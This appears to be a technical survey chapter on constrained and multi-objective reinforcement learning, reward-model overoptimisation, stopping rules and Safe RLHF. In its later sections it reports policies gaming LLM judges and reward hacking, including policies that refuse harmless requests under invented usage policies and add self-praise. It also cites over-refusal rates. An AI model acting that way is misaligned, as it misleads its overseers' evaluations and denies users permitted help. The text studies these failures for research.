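Memory can partly replace randomness. In an example from Röpke and colleagues, a robot earns 3 points on one objective for collecting a package and 3 points on another for delivering one. Without memory or randomness, it must always repeat the same action, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its discounted totals are 30 on one objective and 0 on the other. If it can remember its last action, it can alternate between the two and get totals of 15.8 and 14.2.

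Even when the Pareto front is convex, many weights can select the same policy. Shah and Jeewa (2025) found it difficult to choose weights that sample a whole front in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*.

With limits, the drawback is instead that the number of problems to solve grows exponentially with the number of objectives. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) solves one problem for every combination of limits on a grid, and treats the result as only a discrete approximation of the front. With ten limits for each constrained objective, two objectives require ten problems, and nine require 100 million.

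### Hypervolume

To compare two methods, researchers need a score for a whole set of policies. The most common score is hypervolume, which is the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) of the outcomes that are no better than some policy in the set and no worse than a chosen reference point.

The set of A, B and C has a hypervolume of 68, measured from a reference point at cost 12 and reward 0. B covers a rectangle of 10 × 6, and C adds 2 × 4 above it. Adding D raises the total to 72, and adding the equal mixture of B and C instead of D raises it to 76.

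According to *LEMUR* (2026), hypervolume is popular because it is the only common measure that always scores a set higher than another set it dominates. But hypervolume depends on the reference point and the units of reward, so it can't be compared across tasks. If the reference cost were 20, adding D would raise the hypervolume by less than 3% rather than 6%. A method can therefore miss part of a front and still score well. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test with a dented front, Shah and Jeewa measured similar final hypervolumes for linear weights and for a method without weights.

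### Filling gaps with constrained steps

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the grid by training a few policies and then pushing them along the front. Their method, C-MORL, works as follows:

1. Train a handful of policies, each on a different fixed weighting of the objectives.
2. Discard any policy that another one dominates, and compute the crowd distance of the rest. For each objective, this is the gap between the policy's two neighbours divided by the full range of that objective, and the program adds these numbers up. Keep the policies with the largest totals, since they lie in the emptiest parts of the front.
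3. From each of these policies, take constrained steps that raise one objective while every other objective stays above a fraction β of its current value. Do this for each objective.
4. Add the new policies to the set, and repeat the selection at intervals.

Among the four replies, B has a crowd distance of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 and D has 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so the search would extend B first. When a user later supplies weights, the program picks the stored policy with the highest weighted score, without retraining.

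The constraint in step 3 guides the search but doesn't keep any objective above a fixed level. With β = 0.9, an objective may lose up to 10% at every step, which can leave as little as 35% of it after ten steps. Liu and colleagues enforce the constraint with a logarithmic barrier, a term that falls towards minus infinity as the policy approaches the threshold. They found CPO hard to use with more than two objectives.

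They tested C-MORL on ten tasks. The table gives the mean hypervolume on six of them, with the spread between runs.

| Task | Objectives | C-MORL | Best competing method | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 2 | 1.39 ± 0.01 | 1.26 ± 0.01 | 10⁵ |
| Hopping robot | 3 | 2.29 ± 0.01 | 1.94 ± 0.05 | 10⁷ |
| Four-legged robot | 2 | 3.13 ± 0.20 | 3.10 ± 0.25 | 10⁵ |
| Humanoid robot | 2 | 3.43 ± 0.06 | 3.30 ± 0.05 | 10⁵ |
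| Building heating | 3 | 1.15 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 10¹² |
| Building heating | 9 | 7.93 ± 0.07 | 7.28 ± 0.57 | 10³¹ |

C-MORL had the highest mean on all ten tasks, though on some, such as the two-objective four-legged robot, its lead was much smaller than the spread. With nine objectives, three of the five competing methods reached the 100-hour time limit. C-MORL's running time grows only linearly with the number of objectives. The evidence for crowd distance is weaker. In three runs on a three-objective task, choosing policies by crowd distance gave a hypervolume of 4.10 ± 0.14, compared with 3.91 ± 0.31 for choosing them at random.

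Liu and colleagues prove that with tight enough thresholds, every constrained solution is Pareto-optimal. But such thresholds would exclude parts of the front, so the practical version uses β instead and no longer has the guarantee. The practical version also gives no estimate of how much of the front is still missing.

### Bounding what the search has missed

Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), by Röpke and colleagues, gives such an estimate. It relies on an oracle, which can be any solver that takes a minimum level for each objective and either returns a Pareto-optimal policy above every minimum or reports that none exists.

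Each answer from the oracle rules out part of the plot. If the oracle returns a policy, anything worse can be ignored and anything better on all objectives is impossible. If it finds no policy, the whole region above the minimums is empty. IPRO keeps a list of the corners of the remaining regions. The best corner of a region is at least as good as any policy that could be in it, so the distance from that corner to the nearest known policy limits how far away a missed policy can be. The search stops when the largest such distance falls below a chosen tolerance.

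The table shows IPRO's steps on the four replies, without randomisation. IPRO starts by finding the extremes, A and C. Distance is the larger of the differences in cost and in reward.

| Query | Result | Greatest possible distance to a missed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A and C | 10 |
| Reward above 0, cost below 10 | B | 4 |
| Reward above 6, cost below 10 | D | 3 |
| Reward above 7, cost below 10 | none | 2 |
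| Reward above 0, cost below 2 | none | 1 |
| Reward above 6, cost below 6 | none | 0 |

A developer who accepts a tolerance of 2 could stop after three queries. The worst-case number of queries grows quickly with the number of objectives. If each objective has a range of 10 and the tolerance is 1, IPRO needs at most 10² − 9² = 19 queries for two objectives and at most 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 for four.

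A constrained Markov decision process can serve as the oracle, with the minimums as constraints and the sum of all objectives as the reward. But finding a Pareto-optimal policy above given minimums is NP-hard if policies can use memory but not randomness. Röpke and colleagues therefore trained neural networks in their experiments to maximise a score based mainly on the smallest margin above the minimums. This training can miss a policy above the minimums, which makes the distance bound wrong. IPRO corrects its records if a later policy contradicts an earlier result, but otherwise the error goes undetected.

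They compared IPRO with three other methods over five runs. The table shows the distance to the furthest missed policy, so lower is better. The true front was not known for every task, so they estimated it by pooling the final results of all methods.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | MO-Reacher (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
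| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS (weighted sums) | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning (weighted sums) | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the fuel needed to reach it. Several of the best policies lie in dents in the Pareto front, and weighted-sum methods missed them. In Minecart, whose front has no dents by design, those methods did best. On hypervolume, IPRO scored far above the weighted-sum methods in Deep Sea Treasure and about level with them in Minecart. IPRO usually needed more training data because it learns one policy at a time.

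### Several objectives under fixed safety limits

Both searches allow any objective to be traded against the others. Another approach keeps the safety limits fixed and varies only the preferences among the remaining objectives. For example, a robot might trade speed against energy use but never exceed its collision limit. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy constrained-Pareto optimal if it meets every limit and no other policy that meets them dominates it.

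Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that deleting the unsafe policies from an ordinary Pareto front doesn't produce the Pareto front of the safe policies. Suppose the cost limit is 3. One policy scores 5 on speed and 5 on efficiency at a cost of 2, and another scores 7 and 6 at a cost of 9. The unsafe policy dominates the safe one, so it is the only policy on the ordinary front, and deleting it leaves nothing.

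Training for several objectives at once often causes gradient conflict, where a step that improves one objective makes another worse. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) found in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the objectives' gradients opposed each other in 36% to 53% of training steps on simulated robots. Suppose two objectives have gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1). A step of length 1 along their average raises the first objective by 3.79 but lowers the second by 0.63, because the larger gradient dominates the average.

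Kim and colleagues' method, CoMOGA, turns the objectives into constraints. It computes how much each objective could gain from a step devoted to it alone, and multiplies that gain by the user's weight for the objective. It then looks for the smallest step that achieves all these gains and keeps the predicted costs within their limits, and shortens the step if it is too long. In the example, with equal weights, the resulting step is (0.38, 0.92), which raises the objectives by 1.53 and 0.54. If the current policy breaks a limit, CoMOGA ignores the objectives and takes a recovery step, much as CPO does. A single network learns to imitate the updated policies for many different weights, so users can change the weights after training.

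On walking-robot tasks with two objectives and three safety limits, CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume of the methods tested and met every limit. It did the same on four navigation tasks, while two of the other methods broke a limit on at least one task. Replacing CoMOGA's conflict avoidance with a weighted sum lowered the hypervolume on the walking tasks, and handling the limits with multipliers made training unstable.

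Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the policies may cover only a narrow part of the front. A Pareto-optimal policy can move along the front only by giving up some of one objective. CoMOGA doesn't allow that, but C-MORL does, because β lets the other objectives fall a little at each step.

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Balanced*, combine a similar conflict-averse step with CRPO's switching rule. On a walking task with a cost limit of 1.5, their method scored over 600 for movement, while the earlier method LP3 scored about 250. Both methods scored about 800 for keeping the body at the right height. They also found that adding the cost as another objective, while keeping the limit, improved both safety and reward because the policy stayed further from the boundary.

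Neither method rules out violations during training. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm avoids them with high probability, but only for problems with finitely many states and actions, and only if the developer already has a policy that is strictly within the limits. In the basic version, the developer must also know that policy's exact costs.

### Offering a front or fixing one limit

A Pareto front shows the trade-off at each limit. In the example, reward rises little once the limit passes 2, which someone who set a single limit before training wouldn't see. Users also want different trade-offs, and a stored set of policies lets them change their minds without another training run.

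Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, built an adjustable language model of this kind. They trained four copies of one model on human comparisons: one to be helpful, one to be unhelpful, one to be harmless and one to be harmful. Subtracting the weights of the unhelpful copy from those of the helpful copy gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and the other two copies give one for harmlessness. The final model is

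θ = θ_base + η₁ · (helpfulness vector) + η₂ · (harmlessness vector),

where θ stands for the network's weights. Changing η₁ or η₂ takes seconds and needs no training. The table compares the result at η₁ = η₂ = 1 with two other methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Safe RLHF trains with a cost limit, and Reward Soup averages the weights of models trained on separate rewards.

| Measure | Preference vectors | Safe RLHF | Reward Soup |
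|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (reward model) | 2.00 | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Harmlessness (negative cost) | 3.25 | 5.44 | 5.57 |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 10.1% | 21.2% | 18.9% |
| Training time on eight H100 chips | 4 hours | 19 hours | 31 hours |

Preference vectors gave more helpful replies than Safe RLHF and half as many needless refusals, but did clearly worse on harmlessness. Human judges preferred their replies for helpfulness in 78% of pairings, compared with 32% for Safe RLHF, and for harmlessness in 52%, compared with 55%. When Liang and colleagues built the vectors with PPO and reward models instead of training directly on the comparisons, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores rose to 2.47 and 5.93, but the model refused 70% of harmless questions.

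The same flexibility is the main argument for a fixed limit. Setting η₂ to a negative number makes the model more harmful, and no setting guarantees that the expected cost stays below a given level. Li and colleagues point out more generally that if safety is another weighted objective, whether a policy is safe depends on the weights someone chooses. That is hard to defend when the user gains the extra reward and other people suffer the harm. Constrained-Pareto search avoids this by letting users choose only among the other objectives.

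Someone must still choose the safety limit, and a Pareto front would help. But mapping the part of the front beyond an acceptable limit means training and running policies that exceed it. Developers can do this with a language model in a closed test, where no user sees the replies, but testing such a policy on a physical robot can cause the harm that the limit is meant to prevent.

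## When to stop: a rule with a proof and a rule from measurement

The methods described so far train the policy until no allowed change raises the reward model's score further. But that score is only a proxy for how well the policy serves people, and the policy that serves them best may come earlier in training. Overoptimisation means raising a proxy past the point where performance on the true goal begins to fall. A stopping criterion is a rule for ending training before that happens.

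### How the true score rises and then falls

Human judgements are expensive, so for years researchers often saw overoptimisation but seldom measured it carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained language models with PPO to score highly on a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

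The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let x be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

x · (α − β log x),

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The curve peaks at log x = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when x is e times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. If α is three times β, for instance, the peak comes at a divergence of about 55, and by about 403 the policy is no better than when training began.

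Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score fell after its peak. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never drop.

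In these experiments, a KL penalty helped only by ending optimization sooner. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so Gao and colleagues compare its effect to early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

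The pattern also appears in newer models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, policies trained on their scores kept getting higher scores from them, but eventually got lower scores from the gold judge.

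Sometimes a policy does not improve even early in training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models to solve school mathematics problems, with a language model judging whether each answer looked correct. The table shows the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters over 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers that the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
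|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

In all 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose more than four percentage points above its starting value. The judges were only part of the reason, because rewarding this small policy for truly correct answers also gave no detectable gain, though the same reward raised a larger policy's accuracy by about five points. In runs like these, accuracy has no peak that a stopping criterion could detect, and the best choice is close to not training at all.

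### The path of steepest ascent

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. In the space of occupancy measures ρ, a reward function acts like an arrow pointing towards higher-scoring policies. Part of the arrow may point out of that space, and that part has no effect on which policy is better. Adding 100 to every score, for example, changes only this part. Removing it gives the projected reward. The angle between the projected proxy reward and the projected true reward measures how much they disagree. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders.

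Steepest ascent always moves in the direction that raises the proxy most per unit of distance. In the interior of the polytope, this is the direction of the proxy arrow. Moving in this direction also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy arrow and the true reward's arrow is less than 90°.

Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero and can't fall further. The path then follows the face in the allowed direction closest to the proxy arrow. This new direction can be more than 90° from the true reward even if the proxy arrow isn't, in which case the true reward falls.

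The three earlier replies show this. The reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 6 and 10. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 6 and 4, because C is less useful than it looks, and training starts from equal probabilities with no cost limit.

| Point on the path | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5.33 | 3.33 |
| Bend, where A reaches zero | 0 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8.50 | 4.75 |
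| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10.00 | 4.00 |

On the first segment, probability moves from A mostly to C and slightly to B, and both rewards rise. Once A has no probability left, the only way to raise the proxy is to move probability from B to C, which lowers the true reward.

The slope of a segment is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance in occupancy space. Here it is 7.1 before the bend and 2.8 after it. The slope never increases along the path. If a later segment were steeper than the current one, a straight line from the current point to the end of that later segment would also be steeper. The polytope is convex, so it contains that line, and steepest ascent would have followed it. Later segments therefore point further away from the proxy arrow, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training goes on.

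Gradient-based training follows this path only roughly. CPO, for example, limits its steps by KL divergence and not by distance in occupancy space.

### A stopping rule based on an angle

Suppose a developer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. A move at an angle φ to the proxy arrow can then be at most φ + θ away from the true reward. If the sum is no more than 90°, the true reward cannot fall. If it is more, some reward function within θ of the proxy does fall. The cosine of φ is the slope divided by the length of the projected proxy reward, so the rule is to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

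(J_R(πᵢ₊₁) − J_R(πᵢ)) / ‖ρᵢ₊₁ − ρᵢ‖ < sin(θ) · ‖projected proxy reward‖.

If a path has three segments with slopes 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and the projected proxy reward has length 1, then θ = 30° gives a threshold of 0.5, and training stops before the third segment. Increasing θ to 60° raises the threshold to 0.87, so training stops before the second segment.

In the three-reply example, the projected proxy reward has a length of 7.1 and the true angle is 42.5°, which gives a threshold of 4.8. The second slope is 2.8, below the threshold, so the rule stops training at the bend, with a true reward of 4.75 instead of 4. A policy that always gives B would earn 6, but steepest ascent never passes through it.

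The rule is pessimistic, so it can stop training too early. If the true reward of C were 8, the true angle would be only 9.5° and the true reward would keep rising to 8. A developer who still assumed an angle of 42.5° would stop at the bend, where the true reward would be 7.25.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the slopes never increase, the rule picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case true reward. The worst case covers every reward function of a given size within θ of the proxy. If the slopes sometimes increase, the rule may stop too early, but it still prevents true reward from falling. Setting θ too low is more serious, because true reward can then fall as far as it would without the rule.

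An implementation should use this inequality instead of the paper's pseudocode, which reverses the loop test and continues only while the slope is at or below the threshold. When the starting point is in the interior, the first slope equals the full length of the projected reward. This normally exceeds the threshold, so the printed loop would end before taking a step.

### What the rule prevents and what it loses

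Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas on small simulated problems: grids, grids with a cliff to avoid, trees of choices, and problems with random transitions. For each problem they drew a true reward and another reward at random, and mixed them in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength.

In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. When the proxy was closer to the true reward, the peak tended to come later and the fall tended to be smaller. Short-sighted policies, with low discount factors, were less affected. The number of states made no clear difference, so small problems don't obviously understate the effect.

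With the stopping rule, the true reward never fell. But the rule often gave up a lot of reward, as the table shows for one of the two optimisation methods. The other method gave similar averages.

| Environment | Mean loss of true reward | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Grid with a free path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Grid with random rewards | 29% | 21% | 21% |
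| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

In every environment, at least one run lost more than 99%. In four-fifths of the cases, the true reward would not have fallen, so stopping early could only lose reward. These losses occurred even though the exact angle could be computed, because the proxies were mixed from known rewards. A developer who has to guess a safe upper bound on the angle would stop even sooner. The rule therefore suits problems where a fall in the true reward would be much worse than a missed gain.

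One of the two ways to lose less is to leave the path. Karwowski and colleagues show how to find the policy with the best worst-case reward among all policies. Their objective rewards movement in the direction of the proxy arrow and subtracts tan(θ) for each unit of movement at right angles to it. Every local optimum of this objective is also a global one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a training method of this kind. The method repeatedly estimates the policy's occupancy measure, works out the worst true reward still compatible with the proxy, and trains the policy on that reward.

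The other way is to learn more about the true reward when the stopping condition is met. A better proxy with a smaller θ lowers the threshold, so training can continue. Karwowski and colleagues prove that repeating this process ends at the best policy for the true reward if the bound on the angle can be made as small as necessary. They did not test the process on a practical problem.

### A cost limit as one more face

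The following extension to cost limits is not in Karwowski and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their results. The limit J_C ≤ d cuts off part of the polytope and leaves a new flat face. The remaining region is still convex, and the argument about decreasing slopes needs only convexity. The stopping test compares two policies and does not depend on the region they lie in. Steepest ascent can therefore follow the cost face like any other face, and the same stopping rule applies there.

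In the three-reply example, replies A, B and C have costs of 0, 2 and 10, and the starting policy has an expected cost of 4. With a limit of 5, the path soon reaches the cost face. It then follows the face, taking four parts of probability from A and one from C for every five it adds to B, until A has no probability left. The table gives the true reward when the reward model overrates C (true rewards 0, 6 and 4) and when it overrates B (true rewards 0, 1 and 10).

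| Point on the path | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward, C overrated | True reward, B overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.33 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Reaches the cost limit | 22% | 35% | 43% | 6.39 | 3.81 | 4.65 |
| End | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 7.50 | 5.25 | 4.38 |

When the reward model overrates C, the limit helps by keeping the policy away from that reply. The final true reward is higher than at any point on the path without a limit. When the reward model overrates B, the limit does harm. The true reward falls from 4.65 to 4.38 as the policy moves along the cost face, whereas without the limit it would rise to 10.

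The true angle is 42.5° in the first case and 31.4° in the second, which gives thresholds of 4.8 and 3.7. The slope along the cost face is 3.1, below both thresholds, so the rule stops at the limit in both cases. Stopping there is right in the second case but wasteful in the first.

The rule protects only against errors in the reward model. A move along the cost face leaves the estimated cost unchanged, so it is perpendicular to the cost model's arrow. By the same theorem, if the cost model may be wrong by any angle, however small, then some cost function within that angle increases during the move, and it could be the true one. Stopping early cannot rule this out, so the developer would have to set d lower to leave a margin for error.

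### Proxy points: measuring where a score stops being useful

Moskovitz and colleagues look for the stopping point by experiment. They define a proxy point as the reward model score beyond which increases make the true evaluation worse. Training should bring each score up to its proxy point and no further.

In the experiments, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote the next line in everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. Two scores served as rewards. METEOR measures how closely the words of a reply match those of the real reply. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise.

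As the true evaluation, they averaged six other automatic measures, three of text quality and three of variety. They chose these measures because both rewards could be overoptimised against them, and did not intend them to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show how to handle overoptimisation, but not how often it occurs.

When they trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. To find a joint proxy point, they plotted the evaluation scores from all these runs against both rewards, fitted a smooth surface (a degree-10 polynomial) and took its highest point. The joint point was 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, which differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately. Because the rewards are correlated, the best place to stop raising one depends on the level of the other.

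The surface predicts the evaluation from the two scores alone, but two policies with the same scores can write quite different replies. A point found with one training method may therefore not be right for another.

### Limits used as stopping points

Constrained training can hold a score at a chosen level, so Moskovitz and colleagues used the proxy points as limits. The table lists the versions they compared.

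| Method | What it tries to do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of the two rewards | Stay close to the original model |
| PPO-SAT | Bring both rewards as near as possible to their proxy points | None |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum | Each reward at most its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | Each reward at least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | Each reward equal to its proxy point |

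All-PPO uses the familiar constraint J ≤ d, but J is a reward instead of a cost. The last two methods reverse the usual problem. The developer decides how much reward is enough, and training searches for the policy that reaches that level with the least change, measured by KL divergence.

μ-PPO has no way to lower a reward that overshoots its proxy point. The multiplier in ξ-PPO can also be negative, which pushes the reward back down.

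ξ-PPO and μ-PPO had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead by the end. Under μ-PPO, the intent score kept climbing past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. All-PPO did worse, probably because its multipliers swung back and forth. To make the comparison fair, Moskovitz and colleagues gave ordinary PPO ten runs to tune its weights, the same number that they had used to find the proxy points. When they trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO held up better. A fixed weighting suits only the length of training for which someone tuned it, while a target level doesn't depend on when training ends.

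Setting the limits 10% lower gave faster progress at first but a lower final score, while setting them 10% higher led to overoptimisation. The joint proxy point worked better than the two separate ones.

Neither reward in these experiments measured harm. A developer could add a safety limit J_C ≤ d to ξ-PPO, so that the proxy point sets how far to raise the reward and d sets how much harm to allow. Moskovitz and colleagues did not test this combination. The developer would also need to check that some policy meets both conditions, because if none does, the two multipliers would keep growing and pull the policy in opposite directions.

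### Finding the limits in a single run

Ten exploratory runs take a lot of compute for a large model, so Moskovitz and colleagues also used the Nelder-Mead method to search for the limits during training. This method needs only evaluation scores, not gradients.

The method keeps three candidate pairs of limits, which form a triangle. For each pair, ξ-PPO trains the policy towards those levels, and the program then measures the evaluation score. The program then tries replacing the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. For example, if the worst pair is 0.42 for intent and 0.18 for METEOR, and the others are (0.46, 0.20) and (0.44, 0.16), the midpoint is (0.45, 0.18) and the next pair to try is (0.48, 0.18). If the new pair is the best so far, the program tries a point further in the same direction. If it is poor, the program tries a point closer to the middle,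 and if that fails too, it shrinks the triangle towards the best pair.

The search gave strong evaluation scores and took 256,000 training steps in one run, compared with about 1.4 million for ten exploratory runs and a final one. The first triangle had to be close to the original model's scores, because otherwise the method proposed pairs that no policy could reach. Moskovitz and colleagues also capped the time spent on any one pair at an eighth of the run. Some searches ended at a local peak of the surface. The range of reachable pairs was small enough that the first triangle may already have contained a fairly good one.

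### What each rule must know

The angle rule needs an upper bound on θ but no further access to the true reward. Proxy points require no assumption about how the reward model errs, but they do require repeated evaluations of the true reward. With human judges, that means pausing the run and paying for new ratings each time.

For a language model, the angle is very hard to bound. With one reply per prompt, the cosine of the angle for a given prompt is the correlation between the proxy and true scores over all possible replies, each counted equally. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26°. But nearly all possible replies are gibberish that no judge has scored, so a correlation measured on ordinary replies gives little information about θ. The occupancy measure is far too large to compute exactly. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from samples, which may take a lot of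 computation and give noisy results, and they ran the rule only on small problems.

Measurement can fail because training can find replies that mislead the evaluator too. When Liu and colleagues used training judges that reason before scoring, the policies learned to earn very high scores from the gold judge by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding a note declaring the refusal appropriate. One such policy, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A rule that stops training when the evaluation score falls would never have ended this run.

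### Newer stopping rules

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule that needs neither an angle nor a true evaluation during training. It sets a budget K for the KL divergence from the original model, based on the number M of comparisons used to train the reward model:

K ≈ log(pM),

where p is the fraction of all possible replies that would suit a given prompt. A divergence of K allows roughly the same gain as picking the best of e^K replies, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M replies. Beyond that point, further optimisation has no information to draw on. If p = 1, a thousand comparisons support a budget of about 7 and a million support about 14, so a thousand times more data only doubles the budget.

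In Aouad and colleagues' model, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to the square root of min(K, log M), apart from the effect of p. To test this, they trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M without the square root explained almost as much, at 99.0%.

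These results support the link between data and the size of the peak more strongly than they support the budget itself. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted up to 8,192 sampled replies per prompt and did not train any policies. Selecting the best of 8,192 corresponds to a divergence of about 8, while log M for the largest dataset is 12.6. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selection, so a budget that suits selection might stop a reinforcement learning run much too soon.

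Other rules detect a decline as it happens. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops a run after its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best saved version. In the paper's tests, the rule stopped 99% of the overoptimised runs and only 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on the training loss levelling off caught just 38% of the overoptimised runs, because the loss levels off in healthy runs too. Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

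All these runs were simulated, and Zhang and colleagues built a rise and fall into the overoptimised ones. Real evaluation scores may stay flat for a long time. If the true score is constant and the measurement errors are independent, three successive scores are in falling order one time in six, so a long plateau would soon trigger the rule by chance.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for methods that sample several replies and keep one with a high score, the true reward has at most one peak as selection becomes stronger. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, finds that peak but again requires access to the true reward.

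A detector of reward hacking can replace the evaluation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes early stopping triggered by one such measure, called MOP. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama2-7B policies stopped this way won more comparisons than policies trained with a KL penalty.

Testing such detectors requires an agreed definition of when reward hacking begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the start as the first step at which the gap between the proxy and a clean reward and the amount of shortcut behaviour both pass set thresholds. It finds this step for each of 12 pairs of thresholds and uses the most common answer. Biases in tone and wording tended to appear early, and self-praise later.

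However, the start of hacking is not necessarily the best time to stop. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge began accepting many more wrong answers before the accuracy of the sampled training answers peaked. Most of that later gain probably came from less random sampling rather than better problem-solving, so stopping when hacking began may have sacrificed little real improvement in this case.

*SimHack* (2026) is a simulator designed to predict the onset of hacking before training starts. It is built on records of 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, and its predictions were more accurate than estimates from five real runs with the same settings. Using it to choose and order the training problems delayed the onset by 96.6% and improved task performance. Ordering problems from easy to hard made hacking worse, and sampling more answers per problem made it start sooner.

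## Safe RLHF: a language model trained with separate reward and cost models

In October 2023, Dai and colleagues at Peking University published Safe RLHF, which applies constrained training to a chat model. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they believe their method was the first to combine it with a cost limit. They trained separate reward and cost models on human judgements, trained the chat model using PPO with a multiplier, and ran the whole cycle three times.

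### Two rankings for each pair of replies

Developers usually ask annotators which of two replies is better overall, but that question is hard to answer when the request is dangerous. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help in becoming a serial killer. One reply refuses, and the other starts to explain what to plan. The second reply follows the instruction more fully, so an annotator who can give only one verdict has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and different annotators will weigh them differently.

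In Safe RLHF, annotators first mark each of two replies to a question as safe or harmful. A reply counts as safe only if, read together with the question, it poses no risk in any of 14 categories: hate speech, discrimination, violence, financial and property crime, privacy violations, drugs and weapons, non-violent unethical behaviour such as cheating, sexual content, controversial politics, terrorism and organised crime, self-harm, animal abuse, child abuse, and misinformation about ethics, law and safety. They then rank the two replies independently for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

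Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of safety rankings, but on only 61.7% of overall rankings. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements and less than 80% of the overall ones. The separate rankings are still noisy, since two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. The 70 annotators, selected by a test from about 200 candidates, were trained and given written guides because early discussions showed that people could find it hard to separate helpfulness from safety.

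### A cost model with a fixed zero

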